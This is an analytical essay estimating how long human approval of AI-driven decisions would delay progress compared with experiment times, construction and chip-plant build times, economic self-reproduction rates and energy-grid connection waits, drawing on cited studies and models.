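If the rest of rentosertib's development goes at the average pace, the whole path will take about 12 years, including 1.3 years (11 percent) of regulatory review. Better design would have saved one to two and a half years. Waiting two weeks for a person to approve the molecule would use up little of that saving, since two weeks is around 0.3 percent of the total. Approving 200 molecules one at a time, at one day each, would take more than six months, but a chemist could approve them in batches, as the laboratory presumably makes them that way.

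### When experiments run on computers

Experiments in AI research mostly consist of training and testing models on computer chips, with no need to wait for cells to grow. Many of these experiments take minutes or hours, so approval can take far longer relative to the experiment than it does in medicine.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI systems choose such experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each run was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and used the best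 expert attempt on each task as the standard for comparison.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needs about 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieves in 40. AI systems' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

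Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment at a time, so twice the efficiency means half the time on the same chip. They point out that this isn't the same as needing half as many chips. A longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results, while extra chips only allow more tests in each round.

They also tested whether models could skip experiments by predicting their outcomes. On 1,173 past experiments from four of the tasks, the best models had closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. That supports the view that good researchers will need fewer experiments, at least where experiments resemble earlier ones and give a clear score. It's weak evidence about whether models can predict what a new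 drug will do in a human body.

The tasks were also easier to learn from than much real research. Scoring typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested lost half their efficiency or slightly more, though the drops weren't statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck.

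No person approved experiments during the AI systems' runs, so none of the cycle was spent waiting for human decisions. Suppose Opus 5.5 reaches the experts' score with ten experiments over 17 hours. Waiting an hour for approval before each experiment would increase the total to 27 hours, nearly 60 percent longer. A single one-hour approval of the research plan would add about 6 percent.

An AI company could reduce the loss in the first figure by letting other projects use the chips during the wait. It would then lose little computing time, and if chips are the limit on its research, total output might fall by much less than 60 percent. Each project would still go through fewer rounds a month, so the company would learn more slowly from that project's results.

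It is harder to say how much experiments limit AI research in practice. The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

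In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the claim that experiments will cap growth, at least in this field and for now. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

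One reply gives experiments a larger role. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses an equation in which

software progress = (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

where labor includes work done by AI. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier set of estimates, fits this view: *My picture of the present in AI* has engineers working 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need computing power as well as labor.

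The equation has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough labor can always make up for scarce chips. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, which Benjamin Jones considers typical, progress could be at most 2.2 times as fast if labor were unlimited but the supply of chips stayed fixed. METR's finding doesn't show which elasticity is more accurate, because Anthropic's chip supply was growing. How long that supply can keep growing depends on how fast companies can build data centers.

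METR's estimate of the overall pace also doesn't show how much of Anthropic's research cycle is spent waiting for human decisions. Waiting a day for approval would hardly slow a month-long training run, but waiting an hour for approval would make a ten-minute test take seven times as long. A researcher who needed 50 such tests in sequence would wait 50 hours for permission to do about eight hours of work.

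## How fast factories, chips and data centers can be built

An AI company can't use more computing power until someone has made the chips and built a data center to hold them. New laboratories, power plants and robot factories also take time to build. These projects usually take a year or more today, so a week spent approving a design would add little delay.

Those build times are for human crews, though. The argument that human approval would add little delay assumes that construction will stay slow even when machines do all the work, but it may not be much of a limit by then.

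### Build times in 2026

The largest AI data centers draw about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that they take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to one gigawatt. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach a gigawatt between January and July 2026.

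By late November some of these sites were behind schedule. Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment totaled 1,246 megawatts at Colossus 2 and 1,037 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts, Meta's Prometheus 676 and Microsoft's site near Atlanta 636. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, so Abilene's total was probably close to a gigawatt, while Meta's and Microsoft's sites most likely hadn't reached that level.

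Smaller data centers take less time to build. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as typical. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone and about four years for the power connection. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates lead times of one to two years for a $3 billion data center and two to three years for one that costs $10 billion to $30 billion.

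Chip plants take even longer to build. C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. SemiWiki quotes him as saying that a new plant takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC can sometimes build a little faster. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (October 2026) reported that a new plant should start production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later, although the company may have begun work before the announcement.

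Customers want more chips than TSMC can make. Wei said at a news conference in June that the company was trying not to become the bottleneck (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, describes a shortage of skilled workers that could also slow construction, even where money is plentiful. In a Deloitte survey, 63 percent of data center respondents called skilled labor their top challenge. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, describes a shortage of equipment.

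It is less clear how much these shortages delay data centers. In February, Axios cited a count by the data firm Sightline Climate in which up to 11 gigawatts of capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that reviews every site many times a year, rejects claims of mass delays. Its forecast of how much the largest cloud companies would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months. Both could be right if many of the announced projects were never serious. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on 138 projects, found that projects breaking ground now finish about five months sooner than earlier ones did. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, but its finding is consistent with long delays coming mostly before construction starts.

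So capital limits growth today, at least in AI. But full automation would end the shortage of electricians and welders, since robots would do their work. Today's build times include delays from that shortage, so they are a poor guide to how fast robots could build.

The AI industry's own growth isn't a good guide either. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The industry can grow this fast because it is still small and buys steel, transformers and labor from the rest of the economy. Spending on computing infrastructure was only 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, even after that share had doubled. If the whole economy were to double every ten months, it would have to increase production of all its own inputs at that pace.

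### How fast an economy can copy itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy could do that if robots and AI replaced every worker and production methods otherwise stayed the same. The calculation is in a companion series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

Binder starts from input-output tables. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the answers to tabulate what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, shows how much electricity and ore it takes to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The latest detailed tables cover 2017, and Binder uses 398 sectors from them.

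If nobody consumes anything, each sector's output has three uses. Other sectors use it up as an input, or it replaces worn-out capital, or it adds to the stock of capital. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the output of every sector, *A* the inputs used up per dollar of output, *D* the replacement of worn-out capital, *B* the stock of machines and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output, and *g* the growth rate. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the value of *g* at which every sector can grow at the same pace with nothing left over. Economists also call it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to find it.

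An economy with only two products shows how this works. Suppose that making $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of machines already in place and $0.20 of electricity, that making $1 of electricity a year takes $3 of machines in place, and that nothing wears out. For each $1 of machines it makes a year, the economy then needs $0.50 of machines in its factories and $0.60 in its power stations, or $1.10 in total. If it reinvests everything, each $1.10 of machines adds another $1 a year, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.91 a year and doubles in about nine months. If making machines took no electricity, the rate would be 2 a year. More than half of the machines are used to make electricity, which is a sixth of the economy's output.

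With the real tables and free labor, Binder gets 0.61 a year at the hours factories now keep. Robots and computers aren't free, so the model then charges for them. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a job worth $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. An eight-chip server, with its share of a data center, costs about $425,000 and replaces more than a hundred workers. If factories also run day and night, with normal stops for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 a year, and output doubles in between ten and eleven months. (These rates compound continuously, so 0.79 multiplies output by 2.2 in a year.)

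Other costs then bring the figure down:

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Current hours: growth per year (doubling time) | Day and night: growth per year (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (10.5 months) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) |
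| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) |

All the metals together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, and fuel accounts for more of the loss in that row. Copper is the worst case among the common metals. In an economy ten times as large as today's, mining a ton of it would take about 3.3 times as much capital, but aluminum can replace it in most wiring.

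The figure for robots and computers is less certain. Binder's essay says even a tenfold increase in their cost wouldn't affect growth significantly. In the tables of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the same increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half, which seems significant. A tenfold increase is also a fairly mild test, because the calculation relies on an estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000.

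### Construction delays and consumption

Capital tied up in a building site can't be used to produce more capital. At 5 percent interest, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory. In an economy that grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, the same capital could have more than doubled in that time. Slow construction therefore costs a fast-growing economy far more, which lowers its growth rate. The model's growth rate is the one at which these two effects balance.

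The average wait is about half the building time, because the last materials go in just before the factory opens. The table assumes a wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which means a building time of about a year for structures. Most factories now take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months.

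Even very slow construction doesn't stop growth in this model. If every structure in the economy took four years, about as long as a chip plant takes to reach full output, the average wait would be two years. Before counting the extra mining costs, the economy would still grow at a rate of just under 0.5 a year, doubling in about a year and a half. This is because a delay holds up each project without limiting how many can run at once. To keep growing, the economy has to start the next factories before the last ones are finished, which it can do as long as it has the materials.

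Consumption lowers growth by more than construction does. For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

growth = (*r* − *ρ*)/*η*

Here *r* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. The figures in the table fit a *ρ* of about 0.1 and an *η* of about 1.5. A less patient society, or one that expected a catastrophe to wipe out its investments, would have a higher *ρ*, so it would save less and grow more slowly. But Binder expects rival countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind each other.

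### Why the change would take years

Machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent in the table's economy, construction from 4.7 to about 20 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. The US now makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make other machines, so it would have to build up those industries first.

Binder models this change with a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. In this model, electricity generation, which takes a lot of capital and already makes up a large part of the economy, doubles in about four years and then doubles again in two. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

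Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, compares that rate with two historical ones. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at its fastest, and China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. So the first few years of an automated economy would look like a faster version of past booms, and they would be the easiest years for anyone who has to approve the projects.

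### Two estimates from robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives two rougher estimates of how long robots and similar machines would take to double their own numbers. Both assume today's physical technology, with plenty of AI to run it.

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. From these figures, one note estimates that the sector would need about two years to reproduce its capital. It argues that AI managers could speed this up by a factor of two to four, and settles on roughly a year or less.

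The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its purchase price. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, enough to cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then cut it to about a year, because part of a robot's price today pays for human mental work that AI would do more cheaply.

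The three estimates of about a year aren't really independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and they put less weight on their other method. Their comparison also leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which the full input-output tables include. At the end of their appendix, they say they expect the first doublings to take a few years rather than months or decades. That is close to Binder's result for the transition, and it fits the record better than one year does. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

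### What could keep growth lower

Advanced chips are the most likely exception. Using input-output tables means assuming that doubling the inputs doubles the output, and the tables average a few unusual machines into broad industries. The most advanced chip plants need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make. Even with more money, ASML might not be able to make many more of them for years.

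The delay in bringing a chip plant to full output also gets harder to manage as growth speeds up. If a plant takes four years to reach full output and the economy doubles every year, builders have to start plants for 16 times today's demand. If these plants would normally take 0.5 percent of all economic output, they could take up to 8 percent. An economy that reinvests most of its output could pay for that, but ASML and its suppliers would also have to grow 16-fold ahead of time.

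So far, a lack of money doesn't seem to be limiting chip production. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending out of its 2025 earnings. According to SemiWiki, TSMC raised that spending by about a third, from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. If chip output eventually grew at that rate and limited the growth of everything else, the growth limit would be much lower than Binder's, but still far above the growth rate of any rich economy today.

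Models of this kind assume that output is proportional to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) raises a more general objection, calling that assumption fragile. If returns to capital diminish even slightly, so that output rises with capital raised to a power *α* just below 1, growth eventually fades.

How quickly growth slows depends heavily on *α*. With *α* at 0.9, the growth rate falls by only about a fifth while capital grows tenfold, and halves only after capital grows a thousandfold. With *α* at 0.7, it halves after a tenfold increase. Either way, the economy would go through several fast doublings before growth slowed much, so diminishing returns would probably come too late to keep the loss from waiting for human approval small in the early years.

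The Foundation's essay also discusses who would buy all this output. If the owners of capital spent their whole income on more capital, production would far exceed consumption and profits would collapse. Judging by Binder's figures, this seems some way off, since giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

The most obvious objection to all these estimates is that they assume full automation. Binder accepts this and argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right, and tasks that only people can do would certainly change the result. But the objection doesn't support the claim that requiring human approval holds back little because construction is slow. An approval rule has to be measured against full automation. If full automation never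 arrives, the rule holds back less because AI can do less, and build times have little to do with it.

### When design is the slow part

Physical limits also could turn out not to be the main constraint on growth. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that as people get richer, they spend more on goods like medical equipment and less on things that are simply big. Growth might then come more from increasingly elaborate hospitals than from ten houses per person. Research, design and coordination may limit the supply of such goods far more than steel and concrete do.

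The essay uses the example of an MRI scanner, which often costs more than $1 million. Much of that pays for specialized equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers, so the price of each unit includes a large share of the cost of the skilled work that went into designing it. If AI made that work nearly free, scanners could become much cheaper and factories could make many more of them. The author got the cost breakdown from a chatbot and doesn't trust its exact figures, so the example is more a plausible mechanism than a measurement.

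A person can approve a factory's software while the walls go up, so the approval adds little delay. But if the slow part of making something is deciding what to make, and AI does that in an afternoon, there is no long physical wait during which people can approve the decision. This would weaken the case that human approval adds little delay, in a different way from Binder's calculation. A reader who replied to the essay added that people will probably want to keep judging which products are useful and what to make next, and that this could take more work than most forecasts assume.

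### Approval in an economy that doubles every year

Construction would still limit growth under full automation, as the claim's first premise says, but the limit looks very high. Binder's rate of 0.32, which includes consumption and delays and assumes factories run day and night, means growth of about 38 percent a year. If people reinvest everything, the rate is 0.59, or about 80 percent a year. Rich economies grow by about 2 percent. The comparison is loose because Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. But even if the estimate is several times too high, approvals could limit growth long before construction does.

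In the model, human approval would be one more delay, and the loss would depend on when it comes. Suppose a factory takes six months to build. If a person approves its design before anyone orders the steel, and the designers submit it early enough, no capital stands idle and growth hardly changes. But the finished factory might instead wait three months for someone to approve the system that will run it. If every factory had to wait like this, growth would fall from about 0.70 to 0.61 a year, interpolating between the entries in Binder's table of delays and leaving out the extra mining costs and consumption. The doubling time would lengthen by less than two months, but after five years output would be about 36 percent lower than without the wait. By comparison, in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, running three months late lowers output by about half a percent.

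## How fast energy supply can grow

In parts of the United States, connecting a new data center to the grid takes longer than building it. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* gives under two years for construction and up to seven years for a grid connection in congested areas such as Northern Virginia. If a person took two months to approve the design during that wait, the data center would open no later. How long energy limits can keep approval from adding delay depends on what causes the wait, since some causes would disappear much sooner than others.

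### Plants, lines and paperwork

"Power shortage" can mean three things, and the US has some of each. A region may have too few power plants. It may have enough plants but too few lines to carry the electricity to where people need it. Or customers may be waiting because the grid operator hasn't yet worked out how to connect them.

PJM, the country's largest grid operator, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to cover the demand it expected, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, expects to fall short in the summer of 2028. Both are shortages of generation, but slow connections contributed to PJM's. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting five years or more to connect to its grid. Connecting 30 percent of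 them would have reduced the $14.7 billion that suppliers paid for capacity in 2025 by 63 percent.

When the transmission lines into a city are full, the grid operator has to run expensive plants nearby while cheaper ones farther away stand idle. Works in Progress puts the cost of this and similar inefficiencies at $11.5 billion in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that the Abilene data center site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new lines were built, which would take years. Allianz estimates that the US would have to build about 8,000 kilometers of high-voltage line a year to meet projected demand, roughly ten times what it builds now.

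### Getting connected

Power plants and large users go through much the same steps:

1. The developer files a request to connect.
2. The grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand, looks for overloads and estimates what it would cost to prevent them.
3. The developer sees the price and decides whether to continue. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The operator works out the physical connection and quotes a second price.
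5. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks how long power plants and batteries take to connect to the grid. According to its July 2026 figures, which the American Public Power Association summarized, the median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the median time from request to commercial operation was more than five. In 2005 the median plant waited less than 20 months. The laboratory's figures don't cover data centers, whose waits depend heavily on location, but Electrical Contractor reports a similar wait for them, typically four years for a power connection.

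The process is slow partly because most of the projects in it will never be built. Requests cost little, so developers file several for one project, or file before they have customers. Of the capacity that entered the queues from 2000 to 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had been withdrawn. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build. Most operators have started to study projects in groups, which makes each withdrawal less disruptive.

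At the end of 2025 the queues held 2,061 gigawatts of plants and batteries, 10 percent less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. About 536 gigawatts had a draft or signed agreement. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that projects finished in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5. But by June the trade group Advanced Energy United had seen no evidence that operators were processing requests faster, as Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*. Even expedited projects take years. In October PJM approved 2.1 gigawatts through an expedited process and expects those projects to be running by mid-2029, according to Howland (2026) in *PJM approves fast-track interconnection for 2.1 GW from Engie, LS Power*.

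Requests from large users seem an even poorer guide to real demand. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that these requests totaled 438 gigawatts in Texas in June, almost 90 percent of it for data centers. ERCOT's record peak demand is 91.1 gigawatts. Texas now sorts large users before it studies them. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026), Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had requests for 312 gigawatts and put forward 45, about a seventh. ERCOT accepted these provisionally, pending an audit in December, and users accounting for 10 gigawatts were already drawing power. Treating the size of a queue as the size of a shortage will overstate the shortage several times over.

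### Demand against supply

Power to American data centers has grown by an average of 19 percent a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2 percent, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden that Arshad (2026) cites in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Forecasts from the US Energy Information Administration, which the World Economic Forum reports, imply that total electricity use will grow by 1.7 percent in 2026 and 2.9 percent in 2027.

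AI's demand for power is growing much faster. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year and that American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. The whole country uses about 480 gigawatts on average.

AI's power use has been able to grow much faster than the grid because it is still only a few percent of the supply, but it can't keep doing so for much longer. Two more doublings after 2030 would bring AI's demand to 400 gigawatts, more than four-fifths of all the electricity the US uses today. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a lower estimate, 50 gigawatts in 2030, and still reaches 500 by 2035 at the same pace. On either path, AI's growth has to slow in the early 2030s or the US has to start building power plants at a rate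 it hasn't approached in decades.

The forecasts could easily be too high. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry expected information technology to need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Some of today's forecasts come from companies that would profit from the construction.

### Turbines, transformers and on-site power

Developers with permission to connect still need equipment. The capacity of gas plants in the queues grew from 247 to 305 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, by Interconnection.fyi's count, but developers planned to finish only 6.3 gigawatts of new gas capacity that year, according to the EIA. At that pace, finishing the plants now in the queues would take 48 years. Orrerie, an unsigned report and therefore a weak source, says that makers of large gas turbines have sold out until about 2029 or 2030, with lead times of around three years. Allianz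 puts lead times for critical grid equipment at several years. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. Under full automation, these delays would probably shrink within a few years as robots built more factories to make this equipment.

Some companies generate power on site instead of relying on the grid. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines there. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days this way. On-site turbine power usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable, but AI companies can afford it. The Abilene project will cost more than $40 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, or over $33,000 per kilowatt.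 An efficient gas plant costs about $2,500 per kilowatt, so building one would add less than 8 percent to the project's cost.

Gas turbines are harder to get than to pay for, and IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. An AI data center's servers can change their power draw by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and a small private power plant struggles to match those swings. On-site turbines also pollute, and nitrogen dioxide levels near xAI's Memphis site spiked after the company installed them. Howden calculates that data centers would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity constant, and considers this unlikely.

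A cheaper way around the queue is to use the grid when it isn't busy. Operators build for a few peak hours a year, and in 2024 about 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. One study found that the US could add 76 gigawatts of new users if they agreed to disconnect for 22 hours a year, a few hours at a time. Batteries could cover those hours. ERCOT already connects power plants before grid upgrades are ready if the plants agree to cut their output when the lines are full. This is a large part of why its queue moves faster than others. Ostrovsky is more cautious about data centers and points out that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

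### A country that builds faster

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. That is about a third of total US installed capacity. These comparisons somewhat overstate the gain in China's output, because 83 percent of the new capacity was wind and solar, which run well below their rated capacity most of the time. If the new wind and solar plants average 15 to 20 percent of their rated capacity, they supply 55 to 70 gigawatts on average, more than a tenth of US electricity consumption. People added this capacity in one year using ordinary equipment.

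So most of the American delay doesn't come from a limit on how fast anyone can build power plants. China's electricity production grew 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. At that rate, supply doubles in a little over five years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

### Is power the lasting bottleneck?

In a Goldman Sachs report that Mills (2026) described for Axios in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, Jason Tofsky, who runs the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking, says that power is "probably the forever bottleneck". Goldman expects data centers worldwide to use 170 percent more power in 2030 than in 2025, or about 22 percent more each year. Its evidence of a bottleneck is mostly American: the long queue, the five-year wait and 86 projects that developers have canceled or significantly delayed since January. These problems are serious, but they describe one country's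 grid in 2026 and are weak evidence that the bottleneck will be permanent. Goldman also has money at stake. In a May paper for investors, *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future*, Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) argued that markets were overlooking the companies that supply power and grid equipment.

CSIS, a Washington research institute that doesn't sell infrastructure investments, reaches a similar view of the present. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing power.

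Works in Progress argues that the US has enough electricity but can't get it to data centers. The article recommends auctioning fast places in the queue for grid connections and rewarding users who disconnect at peak times. It differs from Goldman mainly on how long the problem will last, since a developer who can't connect lacks power whatever the reason. New rules could shorten a queue in a year or two, though new lines would take longer. The article probably puts too much emphasis on delivery, given the generation shortfalls it reports in PJM and Texas. Spare capacity at night doesn't help a region that runs short on a hot afternoon.

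Epoch AI is the most optimistic of these. Ostrovsky says the US will "probably" increase supply enough to keep up with data centers, because companies that can pay for the chips can pay for the power. The record so far supports this. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed to run each year's new chips has been growing by nearly 80 percent a year. Companies would be unlikely to keep buying on that scale if they expected to lack the power to run most of the chips.

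AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which chips limit American AI output at 2024 levels, but power becomes the limit by 2028. Power is probably a tight local constraint now and could become a national one around 2030. How long the national constraint lasts would depend mostly on how quickly the US regains its ability to build energy infrastructure.

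### Energy payback time

Physics and engineering set a much higher limit. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as building it used. Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. If all the energy went into making more panels, each panel would yield a tenth of a new one every day. In general,

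maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

With a payback time of 1.6 years, a country that used all its electricity to build more supply could expand that supply by 64 percent a year, compounded continuously, which would double it in 13 months. Actual growth is far slower because people want the electricity for other things. If the country used 5 percent of its electricity this way, supply could grow by about 3 percent a year.

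Binder works out payback times for every industry from the same input-output tables, again with robots and computers doing all the work around the clock. This time the economy also drops the buildings and equipment it needs only because people work there. The payback time here is how long an industry takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what it supplies indirectly through other industries. He does this for today's mix of energy sources and for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from present-day solar farms:

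| Sector | Payback, today's energy | Growth limit per year | Payback, solar | Growth limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 | 4 days | 88.6 |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 12.3 | 19 months | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 | 19 days | 19.0 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 | 10 days | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

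Energy limits growth more than any other sector, both with today's energy sources and with solar power, but the limit is much tighter with solar. With today's sources, every sector could grow by at least nine times its size a year if it needed only its own output. Because all sectors have to expand together, the whole economy can grow at only 1.15 times its size a year, doubling in about seven months. Free energy would raise that rate to only about 1.5, because machine tools, steel and the other industries that make capital goods would then limit growth. With solar power, electricity alone limits the rate to 0.64, and the other industries lower it to 0.48, so the economy doubles in a little over 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow the faster rate, but Binder warns that they would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out.

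The 1.15 rate is higher than Binder's earlier 0.79, partly because he now leaves out the capital that serves human workers. Neither new rate accounts for consumption. Applying the saving formula behind his earlier table, with the same values, cuts the solar rate from 0.48 to about 0.25 a year. Output would then double in just under three years, or somewhat longer with construction delays.

### How much room energy leaves for approval

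For the next few years, connecting to the American grid will be slow enough to leave plenty of time for people to approve new data centers and power plants. A month of review adds less than 2 percent to a five-year connection. It would add 25 percent to the 122 days xAI took to build a data center, so review would cause the largest proportional delays for the companies most determined to avoid the connection queue. Long waits for power also don't give people more time to review decisions at data centers that are already running, though they do limit how many AI systems there are to make those decisions.

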